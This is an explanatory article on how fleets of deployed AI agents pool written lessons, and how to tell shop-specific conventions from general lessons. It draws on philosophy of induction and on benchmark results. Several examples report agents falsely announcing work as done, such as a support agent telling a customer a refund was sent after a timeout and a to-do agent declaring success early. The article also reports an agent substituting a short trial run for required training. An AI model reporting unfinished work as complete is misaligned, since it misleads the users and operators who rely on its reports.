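# Telling Local Conventions from General Lessons in Pooled AI Agent Experience

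## Agents that share what they learn

Pooled agent experience is a collection of lessons that many copies of one AI agent have written down while working in different places, and that every copy can read. A company that runs the same agent for hundreds of customers can build such a collection with little extra effort, because each copy already leaves a record of its work. Some lessons hold nearly everywhere, but others only describe how one customer does things, and an agent that follows those elsewhere makes mistakes it would otherwise have avoided. The two kinds are hard to tell apart because both are short instructions that worked for somebody.

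### Agents, deployments and fleets

An agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. The tools can be anything a program can operate, such as a search engine or a company's order database. A support agent that handles a complaint might look up the order, read the returns policy, issue a refund and write to the customer. One attempt at one task is an episode, and its step-by-step record is a trajectory. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents the trajectory as a sequence of states, observations and actions that runs until the task ends, so it includes the agent's detours and errors as well as its final answer.

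A deployment is one setting in which an agent works, such as a company, a codebase or a household, with its own users, tools, data and rules. Some researchers call it a "client". A fleet here is many deployed instances of one model or agent system. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "fleet" for a group of specialised agents that work on the same business data, so that a support agent's change to a billing record can affect a planning agent's schedule. Copies of one support agent in unrelated shops don't affect each other in this way, and they can usefully share only what they have learned.

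*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary agent as one that receives a task, works on it, answers and resets, losing whatever it learned. Such an agent repeats its errors. One remedy is to train the model further on its own experience, which changes its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour. Further training is expensive, however, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that it can damage abilities the model already had and that errors are hard to undo afterwards. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and store the experience outside it, as text or explicit rules that the model reads. People can inspect this text and correct or delete individual entries.

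A lesson is a reusable statement or procedure drawn from one or more episodes. A skill is a longer packaged procedure, such as complete instructions for handling a return.

### From a finished task to a written lesson

Most systems that keep lessons as text follow the same cycle. A model reads the trajectory of a finished episode and extracts a few lessons. A model then merges similar lessons. Later agents receive some or all of the lessons in their context, which is the text a model uses to choose its next action.

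In *Daedalus*, Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026) published the prompts for each step of their method. Their agent practises on tasks that another model invents. After each failure, a larger model reads the trajectory and writes lessons that each describe a situation, what to do in it, and the reason if there is one. The prompt forbids names, order numbers and anything else specific to a single task.

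One practice task asked the agent to assign its user to every unfinished task in the user's shared projects in a to-do app. On its second attempt, the agent opened one project, assigned the 12 tasks there, re-read them, and reported that it was finished, but it had missed a second shared project. The larger model then revised the lessons, adding among other things that the agent should check every relevant project before finishing, even if an action appeared to succeed. With the revised lessons in its context, the agent assigned 27 tasks. It then succeeded twice more, reaching the three successes in a row that *Daedalus* requires before keeping lessons.

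Merging is necessary because different episodes keep producing the same lesson. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM, 2026) merged 290 lessons into 191. Text cannot be averaged the way numbers can, as *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) points out, so merging takes a language model. Edy and colleagues merge the whole set in a single model call. They prompt the model to keep exact tool names, drop anything that only makes sense for one task, and keep both of two notes if it is unsure whether they make the same point.

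The simple method of giving an agent every lesson at the start can work well. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, merging left 65 lessons. An agent that received all of them at the start solved 60.2% of the test tasks, compared with 44.3% for the same agent without lessons. When the agent instead received five lessons at each step, chosen by a search for relevance, it solved 54.3%. Five lessons picked at random did about as well. In a simulated shop, where the agent serves customers by conversation, the full set of lessons raised success from 57.5% to 67.5%.

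Full delivery was the better choice for a collection this small, but it includes every lesson in every task, whether or not it fits. In the same prompt, Edy and colleagues tell the agent that the lessons are advisory and may not apply to its task, so the agent has to decide whether to use each one.

All of this takes place inside one environment at a time. In the prompts, a lesson generalises if it carries over from one task to another in the same shop or set of apps. The customer-service extraction prompt even includes an instruction to record any policy rule the agent broke and when that rule applies. This is appropriate for a single shop with a single policy. But if a hundred shops pool their lessons, the collection will mix individual shops' returns policies with sound general practice, all in the same "when this, do that" form.

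### Why fleets pool, and what they pool into

One reason to pool experience is that users of the same agent run into the same problems. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that users were rediscovering the same workflows and failures independently, and it presents a system that keeps one set of skills up to date for all of them. It adds that a single user rarely produces enough evidence to tell a general improvement from an idiosyncratic fix. Pooling can therefore spread a local habit, but it also provides the comparisons that could show the habit is local.

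Sharing experience also has some measured benefit. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an organisation in which every employee has a personal instance of one agent. It compares agents that read only their own user's experience with agents that also read other users'. On a benchmark of tasks on real websites, one model chose the right next step 36.9% of the time without memory, 43.1% with its own user's experience and 47.2% with shared experience added. Across four models, sharing added between 2.4 and 4.1 percentage points. The set-up favours sharing somewhat, because the researchers kept experience of the same website out of the user's own history. On a coding benchmark that depends heavily on each user's own instructions, sharing added between 0.2 and 2.9 points. Shared experience seems to help most when an agent has little experience of its own.

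Companies and researchers are now building agents that share what they learn. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and collects, among other things, recurring mistakes and a team's shared preferences. Knowing about the mistakes may well help other teams, but the preferences often will not. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this division explicit for simulated household robots. The kettle's location stays with the agent that found it, while the procedure for filling and then heating the kettle goes to every agent.

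*MemCo* uses the same layout as most of these designs. Each deployment has a local store that only its own agents read, and a shared store that agents in other deployments also read. Copying a lesson from one deployment's store to a store that others read is called promotion. *CoMem* (2026) deletes the entry from the private memory after copying it to the collective one, while other systems keep the original.

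Having two stores does not settle which lessons belong in each. Part of the confusion comes from the word "scope". In the system that Margalit and colleagues describe, scope means who is allowed to see a memory, which may be one agent, a team or a whole customer organisation. For a lesson, it matters more where following it helps, and permission does not determine that. Every employee may be allowed to read a colleague's notes on how to write code. The procedure in those notes may be worth copying, but the colleague's naming convention, an example from Hu and colleagues, is not.

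Success on a task doesn't show that the lesson learned from it applies elsewhere. In *After the Fix*, Zhang and Lin (2026) study agents that fail a task, use feedback to repair their work until it passes, and then carry the experience over to a new task. They write that "Acceptance validates a source outcome, not the scope of its reuse," meaning that the check shows only that the lesson was right for that task in that setting.

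### Three lessons from a support fleet

Suppose that a software firm runs one customer-support agent for two hundred online shops. Each shop has its own order system and returns policy, and each keeps a ticket, or case record, for every customer request. After some weeks the local stores of a few shops contain these lessons:

- Confirm that a write succeeded before reporting it done.
- A cancelled order that has shipped earns store credit.
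- Post a summary in the ticket before closing it.

A "write" is any tool call that changes a record. In the shop where the confirmation lesson arose, the agent requested a refund, the payment system timed out, and the agent told the customer that the money was on its way. The lesson is similar to the one from the to-do app, where the agent also declared a job finished too early. It doesn't depend on what the shop sells or on its policies, so it would probably help in nearly all of the two hundred.

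The store-credit lesson comes from an example in *FedWorld* (Hou, 2026) in which the same action has different effects. A customer who cancels gets a refund under one retail policy and store credit under another. An agent is right to follow the lesson in a store-credit shop, but the lesson is false in a refund shop. Hou worries about cases where refund shops are the minority, because a rule that most deployments support could then overwrite correct knowledge in the few that differ.

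The ticket-summary lesson is harder to place. The night shift may rely on the summaries, the ticket software may require one to close a case, or a manager may just like to see them. Real systems contain examples of each sort. In Zhang and Lin's tasks, the agent had to open a ticket before acting and close it afterwards, and this duty carried over to new customers even when the decision about the customer was different. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) describes a user whose own routine was to begin the saved text with "Resolution Summary:" and reread the ticket afterwards. A workflow-wide duty and one person's routine can each be stored as a single line about tickets.

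The firm can go wrong in two ways. The first is to promote a local lesson to the shared store. If it promotes the store-credit rule, an agent in a shop that gives refunds may tell a customer that only credit is available, even though the day before it would have answered correctly from the shop's own policy. When a lesson from one setting makes an agent worse in another, the harm is called negative transfer.

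The firm can also withhold a general lesson. If the confirmation lesson stays in the shop where it was written, each of the other 199 shops will send some false refund messages before its agents learn the same thing. This error is harder to notice because the agents keep failing as they did before.

A firm can avoid either error completely by accepting the other. If it promotes no lessons, it never causes negative transfer, as Hou also observes about filters that reject every shared rule, and if it promotes every lesson, it withholds nothing. Most people could probably guess the right decision for the confirmation and store-credit lessons from a sentence of background. But someone who has seen the ticket-summary lesson in only one shop does not yet know which error to worry about.

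## What makes a lesson local or general

That person cannot tell from the records of the shop where the ticket-summary lesson arose whether agents in other shops do better with it than without it. If they do, the lesson belongs in the shared store.

### Scope as a comparison

The scope of a lesson is the set of deployments where it helps. For a lesson L and a deployment d, the effect is:

effect of L in d = expected outcome in d with L − expected outcome in d without L

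The outcome can be success or failure on a task, or a score. "Expected" means averaged over the tasks that come up in d and over chance variation in what the model does. The scope of L is the set of deployments where this effect is above zero. A lesson is general if its scope covers nearly all deployments where its situation can arise, including ones the fleet has not reached yet. A lesson about refunds can therefore be general even though a household robot has no use for it.

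Suppose agents in a store-credit shop handle 80% of cancellations correctly without the store-credit lesson and 95% with it, an effect of +15 percentage points. In a refund shop, the same lesson might lower accuracy from 80% to 50%, an effect of −30 points.

*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) measures a memory's effect this way, by scoring an agent on the same task with and without the memory and taking the difference. Useful memories raised the score by 0.307 on average, while irrelevant ones lowered it by 0.009 and harmful ones by 0.033. An agent with no memory at all scored 0.429, so the useful memories had a large effect and the harmful ones a small one.

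However, a positive average effect can hide tasks that memory made worse. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) ran agents on 120 tasks in each of five fields, with and without memory, and counted the tasks that memory rescued and the tasks that it broke. In formal verification, where the agent has to prove that something is correct, the paper's own method rescued 17 tasks and broke 11, for a net gain of six. These figures describe a whole memory, but a single lesson can also help with some tasks in a deployment and hurt with others. A lesson's scope therefore has to include the conditions within a deployment where it applies, as well as the list of deployments.

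The measured benefit of a record also depends on the baseline. In one set of 100 tasks in Zhang and Lin's study of repaired failures, agents with the repaired record of an earlier task solved 67, agents with the record of the failure alone solved 23, and agents with no record solved 42. The repaired record therefore led to 44 more solved tasks than the failure record, but only 25 more than no record, and the second difference is the relevant one for judging a lesson's scope. Of the 46 tasks that the repair turned from failure to success, the agent with no record also solved 22.

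A lesson's effect also depends on the model that reads it. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) gave six models the same spreadsheet skill, word for word, and their gains ranged from 1.8 to 9.5 points. A second skill, drawn from a weaker model's experience, lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points. *Teaching the Harness* (2026), in which a teacher model writes skills for a student model, found that each student did better with its own library. One reason is that the same failure can call for different lessons. A student that runs out of actions halfway through an inventory needs to query items in bulk, while one that overlooks items needs to search more thoroughly.

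When a firm runs the same model in every deployment, differences in a lesson's effect come from the deployments themselves. This holds only until the firm upgrades the model. If the new model already confirms its writes, a lesson telling it to do so will have no effect anywhere, even though the advice is still good.

### Conventions, facts, conditions and general lessons

Scope describes where a lesson helps. Knowing why it helps makes it easier to predict whether it will help in a deployment nobody has tried.

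Some lessons record a convention. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions as solutions to coordination problems, in which people need to fit their actions together and can do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's conditions. Everyone in the group follows the practice and expects the others to follow it. They have roughly the same preferences, and each wants everyone to follow it as long as nearly everyone else does. There must also be an incompatible alternative that they would have wanted everyone to follow if nearly everyone else had. Americans drive on the right, for example, but each would want to drive on the left if everyone else there did. All of this must be common knowledge in the group.

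*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on an almost purely local convention. A test codebase contained two login modules with the same function. The team had approved one of them, but nothing in the code showed which. Agents without a memory of the decision called the choice "a genuine tie" and guessed. With the memory, the rate at which they repeated an earlier mistake fell from 1.00 to 0.00, in five runs each on a strong model and a small one. A more capable model would still have had to guess without the memory, because the code did not contain the answer. Another team could just as well have approved the other module, and in that team's codebase the same memory would mislead every agent that trusted it.

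A deployment can have conventions even if only one person works in it. *Convention for One* (2026) argues that people coordinate with their own past and future selves, giving the example of a woman who tips over her medicine bottle at night so she will know in the morning that she has taken her pill. The user from the previous section who began every saved text with "Resolution Summary:" may have had a similar reason.

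Returns policies fit Lewis's account less well, because a shop and its customers may want different things and the shop can have business reasons for giving store credit. Several of Lewis's critics hold that a convention need not solve a coordination problem at all. For agents, a looser definition is enough. A local convention is a practice that works in a deployment because it was adopted there, though another would have worked as well. Store credit roughly qualifies, since shops that give refunds also stay in business.

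Other lessons record a local fact, such as the name of the server that holds the order database or the cupboard where a household keeps its kettle. Somebody chose the server's name, but an agent that uses the wrong name usually gets an error, while one that follows the wrong convention may not find out. In one of Zhang and Lin's financial tasks, the request specified mid-year discounting, a way of converting future income into today's money. The agent had a skill from an earlier task that described full-year discounting as approved by the user. It calculated both versions correctly but submitted the full-year one, failing a task it had passed without the skill.

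A lesson that holds only under a certain condition becomes general once someone states that condition. "If a payment request times out, send it again" is good advice when the payment system recognises duplicate requests, but otherwise the agent may charge the customer twice. Adding that condition to the lesson makes it sound in every shop. Agents can sometimes learn such conditions from experience, though the person who wrote the original lesson may never have noticed them.

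The last kind is the general lesson, which works because of something that nearly all deployments share. For example, confirming that a write succeeded helps because any request can fail. The duty to open and close tickets in Zhang and Lin's tasks looks similar, but it may not hold in firms that work differently. Agents with the record of the failed attempt broke this rule in 55 of 100 tasks, and agents with the repaired record did so in 2, but the tasks all shared a ticketing workflow.

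### Truth, age, preference and permission

People who run shared stores also worry about lessons that are false, out of date, personal or confidential. These problems are easy to confuse with scope but need different remedies.

A false lesson, unlike the store-credit lesson, is wrong even in the deployment that produced it, so restricting it to that deployment doesn't help. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) studied good decisions that failed by chance. Language models wrote lessons about these failures, and the lessons swayed an agent's next decision as if the bad luck had revealed a mistake. Asking the models that wrote the lessons to judge the decision instead of the outcome reduced the effect.

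A lesson that was once right can go stale because its scope changes over time. If a shop that gives only store credit for returns starts giving refunds, the store-credit lesson stops applying to it that day, and somebody has to update both the local and the shared collections of lessons.

Two people in the same deployment can have different preferences, so even an accurate list of deployments will not separate those preferences. One manager's wish for short summaries is a fact about that manager, and another manager in the same office may want the detail. *ConMem* (2026) tests personal memories by comparing an assistant's answers with and without them. It sorts the effects into useful, unnecessary, neutral and risky, and counts over-generalisation among the risks.

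The owner of the information decides whether it may be shared. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system at the software company SAP that captures lessons from coding work only with the user's approval. By July 2026 it had processed 900 contributions from selected teams and kept 1,144 memories. The approval establishes only that a lesson may be shared, and the developers were still evaluating whether the memories improve later coding work.

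### Why one deployment cannot settle scope

Most lessons start from very little evidence. In Jayaram and colleagues' collection, 144 of the 191 merged lessons came from a single raw lesson. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) why waiting for more cases from the same shop is not enough to fix this.

Goodman's chapter *The New Riddle of Induction* contrasts two inferences. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have some reason to think that other pieces do, but if one man in a lecture room is a third son, we have no reason to think that the other men there are. Both inferences generalize from one case, so their form cannot explain why only the copper inference is any good. Goodman called regularities that we can extend to new cases "projectible", and looked for a rule that would pick them out.

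To show how hard this is, Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second generalisation predicts that emeralds first examined later will be blue.

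Pooled lessons raise the same difficulty. Suppose one shop has cancelled 500 shipped orders and given store credit for every one. That record fits both "cancelled orders earn store credit" and "cancelled orders earn store credit here and refunds everywhere else". Only an order from a different shop can distinguish between them. Data from one deployment can therefore show beyond reasonable doubt that a lesson works there without showing whether it applies elsewhere.

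The problem is more pressing for agents than in the emerald example, because the generalisation "only in this shop" is very often true, whereas nobody seriously believes that emeralds are grue.

Checking a lesson for names is not a reliable way to tell whether it is local. Accidental regularities often mention a particular room or desk, while laws of nature don't. But Goodman pointed out that "All grass is green" is equivalent to "All grass in London or elsewhere is green", so a general statement can mention a place. A local statement can also avoid mentioning a place, if some description happens to fit only the things there. The extraction prompts in the previous section forbid names and order numbers, but deleting the shop's name from the store-credit lesson makes it look general without changing its scope.

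Philosophers still disagree about how much of this was new. Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that Goodman's case fails because it depends on a perfect symmetry between "grue" and "green". But Norton also notes that people have long recognised that past patterns can continue in many different ways, and this older point is enough to cause difficulty for a fleet.

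### What many deployments can teach

Our knowledge about copper comes partly from what we know about other things. For example, we know that iron samples agree with each other in conductivity, and that men in lecture rooms differ in how many older brothers they have. This background knowledge is an overhypothesis, a belief about which features stay the same within a group and which vary. In Goodman's example of a stack of bags of marbles, if every bag so far has held marbles of a single colour, one black marble from a new bag is good evidence that the rest of that bag is black.

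Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed how a learner can acquire such a belief from data. Their model has two numbers that describe the whole stack when the marbles are black or white. β is the average share of black marbles across bags. α describes how mixed the individual bags are: when it is close to zero, each bag is nearly all one colour, and when it is large, every bag has about the same mixture as the stack. If a learner knows α and β and draws n marbles from a new bag, b of them black, it should expect the share of black marbles in that bag to be

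(αβ + b) / (α + n)

A learner that cannot learn about the stack keeps its starting values of α = 1 and β = 0.5. After one black marble, it expects a black share of (0.5 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.75, however many other bags it has seen. Kemp and colleagues' learner, which had seen ten all-white and ten all-black bags, inferred that α is small and expected 0.99. The formula gives the same figure when α is about 0.02.

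The result is very different if the earlier bags were mixed, each with between 10% and 40% black marbles. Such bags correspond to a β of 0.25 and an α of roughly 14, so drawing one black marble from a new bag raises its expected share of black marbles only from 0.25 to 0.30. The learner has learned that a single draw gives little information about a new bag and that the average of the other bags is a good guide.

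For a fleet, the bags are deployments and the marbles are episodes. Returns policies are like the single-colour bags, because each shop is consistent but shops differ. After one cancellation in a new shop, an agent can be fairly sure of that shop's policy, but it has learned almost nothing about other shops' policies. If about a quarter of timed-out refund requests fail in each shop, those requests are like the mixed bags, and an agent in a new shop should use the fleet's experience from its first day.

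A belief about which kinds of lessons vary also applies to lessons nobody has seen before. Kemp and colleagues point out that a learner who expects each bag to hold marbles of one color will, on drawing its first green marble, predict that the rest of that bag is green. Similarly, a fleet that has learned that policies vary between shops can keep "gift cards expire after a year" local the first time it appears. "The search tool returns at most 20 results" is a much better candidate for sharing after one sighting, because tools tend to behave alike wherever the same software runs.

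With 64 draws, the model's learner learned most about uniformity by drawing two marbles from each of 32 bags. When it drew 32 marbles from each of two bags, it learned a great deal about those two bags but little about bags in general. When it drew one marble from each of 64 bags, it learned nothing about uniformity, because it never saw two marbles from the same bag. A firm that wants to know whether some kind of lesson varies between shops should therefore look at a few episodes from each of many shops and record which shop each episode came from. Merging lessons and keeping only a total support count discards this information.

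Overhypotheses do not fully answer Goodman, who considered a similar reply and objected that it depends on choosing the right groups. Samples of one metal form a useful group, unlike the objects on one desk. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that overhypotheses have to come from somewhere. The learner in their model already knows which marbles came from which bag and that colour is a feature worth tracking. In a fleet, somebody likewise has to decide which shops to group together and whether a lesson concerns policy or tools. If some of the shops share an order system, the right group for a lesson about that system is all the shops that run it.

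### Hard cases

Suppose all two hundred shops in the fleet are American and write dates with the month first. This is a convention, since other countries put the day first without trouble, but it holds across the whole fleet. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treat being a convention as a matter of degree, depending partly on how likely a practice is to arise and to last. For a shared store, the practical answer is to promote the lesson with a note that it holds in America. Without the note, an agent will misread dates from the first British shop that signs up, taking an order dated 3/4, meaning 3 April, as one from 4 March. The confirmation lesson doesn't need a country note, because British payment systems time out too.

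A local rule can have a general reason behind it. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that learns, from a serious failure, never to copy one service's configuration from staging (the test version of a system) to production (the live version). The rule concerns a single service, but the reason for it, that test settings can break a live system, applies in most software firms. It is best to keep the rule within the team and try a broader version elsewhere, such as "check that a configuration is meant for the live system before installing it". The broader version needs its own test, because a rule widened too far, such as "never copy configuration between systems", will get in the way of firms that keep their systems identical on purpose.

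Finally, a rule can be general within one industry. Suppose forty of the two hundred shops are pharmacies and none of them takes back opened goods, while all the other shops do. "Refuse returns of opened goods" then helps in a fifth of the fleet and does harm in the rest, so it looks like a popular local convention. Kemp and colleagues extended their model to such patterns by letting it sort categories into kinds, each with its own α and β. The model infers the number of kinds, with a bias toward fewer. From two examples in each of four categories, it learned that solid objects in the same category share a shape, while non-solid substances in the same category share a material. The firm could identify the pharmacies in its fleet in much the same way, and the lesson would become a conditional regularity with "in a pharmacy" as its condition. If the firm had only one pharmacy among its customers,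 it would see only a shop with an unusual policy.

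## The cost of sharing too widely and of sharing too little

A firm that has seen a lesson in only one shop can share it too widely or too little, so it helps to know how much harm each error does. Researchers have mostly measured this harm in simulations, by carrying experience from one task, user or benchmark to another and counting the tasks that change from success to failure or from failure to success. The measured losses range from a fraction of a percentage point to more than fifty points.

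### Old conventions in a new setting

The cleanest measurement comes from a study that changed only how agents write commands. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. For each task, an agent received ten records of similar tasks that earlier agents had completed successfully, but the records used an older command format than the one the agent now had to use.

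The records made every model worse. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, succeeded in 72.4% of tasks without the records and in 20.1% with them. The larger Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.3% to 69.4%, and the newer gpt-5.4-mini from 78.4% to 59.7%. With the records, gpt-5.4-mini completed 13 tasks it had failed without them, but failed 38 it had completed.

Very little of the text was at fault. When the researchers rewrote 19 of the 877 lines to fit the current format, the two Qwen models reached 82.1% and 88.1%, each better than with no records. Length also hurt the larger model, since cutting the original records to about an eighth of their size recovered more than half of its loss. The same cut brought the smaller model only to 23.1%.

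A command format is a convention, because either format works as long as the agent and the simulator use the same one. The records contained sound advice about household tasks along with an outdated convention. A fleet could easily have the same problem if only some of its customers have upgraded their order system.

A program can correct an outdated format once somebody has written down the old and new forms. A convention about what the answer should be is harder to correct. In the discounting task from the previous section, the new request specified one method, but the agent used another that its record described as user-approved. Zhang and Lin gave the agent the repaired record in three forms: the full history, a short skill, and a mixture of general procedure and specific facts. The agent failed with each of them, but passed when given the record of the original failure in each of the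 same forms. They did not test whether the words about approval caused the mistake.

Zhang and Lin ran agents 3,300 times but don't count how often such conflicts happened, because they found their examples by reading selected runs. Their overall results don't show whether conflicts are rare or are common but offset by useful advice. On 100 tasks from banking, law and consulting, agents that received only text from the earlier task solved 47 without a record, 45 with the full repaired history, 45 with the skill and 40 with the mixture. With the full history, agents solved 11 tasks they had failed without a record and failed 13 they had solved. Some of those changes must be due to chance, since two runs without any record disagreed on 17 of the same 100 tasks.

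The same experiment went much better on the customer-service tasks with the shared ticketing workflow. In one pair of these tasks, the agent could reuse the procedure even though the correct decision was different. The first customer asked to reinstate an insurance policy eight days after it ended, within the 30 days allowed. The second asked after 35 days, so the agent had to refuse. Agents without a record refused but created the ticket already marked as solved. With a skill from the repaired record, the agent refused and also opened and closed the ticket in the right order.

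In 54 tasks, replacing the failure record with the full repaired one removed a ticketing violation. The agent then passed 37 of these tasks but failed 17 for other reasons, so following the workflow did not guarantee success. Still, a firm that refused to share these records because they contained customer decisions would have lost a useful procedure. It would do better to separate the procedure from the decisions and consider whether to share each.

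### Lessons from other kinds of work

Experience from quite different work can help on average. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on six benchmarks, ranging from short programming exercises to repairs in large codebases and machine-learning research. For each task, the agent received the three most similar memories from the other five benchmarks.

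The best format was a short general insight with a title, a description and some advice. With these insights, GPT-5-mini solved 56.0% of tasks at least once in three attempts, up from 52.3%. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 2.6 points and Qwen3-Coder gained 1.8. These gains are modest, and GPT-5-mini's success rate on a single attempt rose by only 1.9 points. Its largest gain, 8.3 points on machine-learning research, appears to come from solving one more task out of twelve.

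The researchers had GPT-5 sort the rescued tasks by how the memory had helped. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the benefit. Most of it came from working habits, such as inspecting the files before editing them and testing each change. These habits are good candidates for general lessons because they hardly depend on what the program is for.

Complete records of commands and their results helped less. They raised GPT-5-mini's average by about one point, but lowered its score on command-line tasks from 31.5% to 27.0% and on machine-learning research from 66.7% to 58.3%. These records contain the same working habits, but also file names, library versions and commands that suited one task.

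Kim and colleagues also examined tasks that the agent solved without memory and failed with it. They describe three kinds of failure:

- **Misleading similarity.** A memory resembles the new task on the surface and leads the agent to make wrong assumptions about it.
- **False confidence.** The agent borrows a way of testing its work, passes its own superficial checks and misses the actual requirements.
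- **Misapplied good practice.** The agent follows a familiar procedure even though the new task calls for something else.

In one case, the agent had to write C++ functions that convert an age in seconds into years on different planets. One of its memories, from a task in R, showed how to write a whole solution into a single new file. The agent copied this pattern and overwrote the C++ files it had been given without checking how they were organised. The researchers describe this as applying an R pattern to C++. But overwriting unread files could break an R project too, so what mattered may have been whether the project already had files.

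In another case, the agent had a sound lesson, which was to check that the data and model files existed before starting an expensive training run. The agent used this as a reason to do a short trial run instead of the full training that the task required. A better estimate of the lesson's scope would not have prevented this, because checking the files first was good advice for this task too.

Kim and colleagues found on three benchmarks that an agent did better with the three most similar memories than with three that a model chose from the twenty most similar before the agent started. The agent solved 58.4% of tasks without memory, 63.0% with the most similar memories, and 59.8% with the model's choices. When a model rewrote the memories to suit the task, the agent solved 60.8%. The researchers suspect that it is hard to know in advance what an agent will need in a task with many steps.

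Superficial similarity can do much more damage when an agent follows a stored procedure exactly. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several memory systems, including the one built into Hermes, an open-source agent framework. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science exercises, an agent without memory solved the tasks about finding a living thing, but Hermes scored −100 on them with one DeepSeek model and −80 with a stronger one. Its memory had supplied a detailed procedure for a goal that looked similar but was the opposite. Hermes carried out the procedure word for word and ended in a state that the benchmark penalises.

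These scores are an extreme case from a benchmark of 23 tasks. Hermes also did badly on AppWorld, where with the weaker model it completed 30.4% of the standard test tasks, while the agent without memory completed 62.8%. Some of that gap may come from the framework, because the agent without memory ran on a different one. On the same benchmark, Jayaram and colleagues found a 7.8-point difference between two agent set-ups that used the same model and no memory. But on a set of web tasks, Hermes with the weaker model did better than the agent without memory.

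A test inside a single system is more informative. Zhu and colleagues built a memory that adds a "do not confuse" warning when it retrieves a procedure whose opposite is also stored. Their agent scored 96.7 on ScienceWorld with the warnings and 78.7 without them, which is slightly below the 80.6 of an agent with no memory. On the web tasks, which contain few opposites, removing the warnings lowered the score by only 1.8 points. The warnings cover just two pairs of actions, heating and cooling, and creating and deleting, so this test provides little evidence about the living-thing tasks.

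The agent misused all of these ScienceWorld procedures in the same simulation they came from. Listing the deployments where each lesson applies would therefore not have helped, because the agent needed to know which goal each procedure was for.

### Other people's preferences

Sharing between users adds the risk that an agent will follow the wrong person's wishes. Hu and colleagues compared two versions of their system, both of which let agents share general experience. In one version, each agent could also retrieve other users' preferences. At least 70% of the retrieved preferences belonged to the current user, if that user had enough of them. The system labelled the rest with their owners' identities and presented them as non-binding hints.

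The additional preferences lowered the average score of all four models, both on a coding benchmark where each user has their own rules and on a set of delivery, shopping and travel tasks. On the coding benchmark, Gemma 4 fell from 57.6 to 50.1 out of 100 and Gemini 3 Flash from 69.0 to 63.0, while the other two models lost one to two points. On the other tasks, the losses ranged from 0.2 to 3.2 points.

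Part of the harm probably came from crowding, because each preference from another user can displace one of the current user's. When the researchers stopped reserving places and ranked all preferences by similarity, on average fewer than two in ten of those selected belonged to the current user, and performance fell.

But agents also acted directly on another user's preferences. Hu and colleagues had a model audit the failed tasks for outputs that contained a specific value from another user's preferences. A case counted only if the current user's preferences did not support the value and using it broke a requirement of the task. The audit found such cases even though the labels identified the owner and the instructions told agents not to use other people's values in this way. Labeling a lesson with the shop it came from may therefore not stop agents elsewhere in a fleet from following it.

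### What agents lose when lessons stay local

Hu and colleagues also measured the opposite error. Their largest gain from sharing on web tasks, 4.1 points, came from a test in which no agent had experience of the website in its task. They also tested agents on the same 252 tasks with the same examples divided differently among the 20 simulated users. Sharing added 1.3 points when agents had experience of the website for about half of the tasks, and made no real difference (−0.1 points) when they had it for nearly all of them.

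Keeping a lesson local therefore hurts new customers most, and the harm shrinks as their own agents gain experience. If new shops join a support fleet every month, the problem will keep recurring.

The benefit of sharing also depended on the quality of the shared material. These agents learned from human demonstrations, and when Hu and colleagues replaced all the demonstrations with agents' own attempts, including the mistakes, the advantage of sharing shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. Most fleets will pool agents' attempts, so they can probably expect a gain of less than 4.7 points unless they filter out the bad attempts.

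A cautious firm might share only a short list of well-established rules. Jayaram and colleagues at IBM tried something similar within one environment, AppWorld. They asked a model to reduce their agent's lessons to a small set of highly relevant rules, and it produced twelve sensible ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of the 168 test tasks without any lessons, 82.7% with the twelve rules, and 89.3% with the full set of 191 merged lessons. The short list therefore raised the completion rate by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for the full set.

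The researchers' figures suggest that the 144 lessons the agent had derived only once explain less of the difference than the researchers claim. The other 47, each derived at least twice, brought the model to 85.7%, so the 144 added 3.6 points. That is about six tasks, and the researchers treat differences of fewer than about five as noise. Much of the loss came from compressing the lessons into twelve rules.

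Results from IBM's own assistant, CUGA, also suggest that rarely derived lessons matter. With another model, CUGA completed 87.8% of the tasks without lessons, 88.4% with the 29 lessons that had the most support and 93.2% with all 164. Each figure is an average of two runs.

The weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with fewer lessons. It completed 39.9% of tasks without lessons, 51.2% with all 199 of its own, and an average of 55.4% over two runs with about 29 of them. This smaller set combined a fixed core of frequently derived lessons with a few from tasks similar to the current one. The remaining lessons came from the same simulated environment, so the amount of text was probably a bigger problem than lessons from the wrong place. Each model in this study wrote its own lessons, which makes it hard to separate how well a model reads lessons from how well it writes them.

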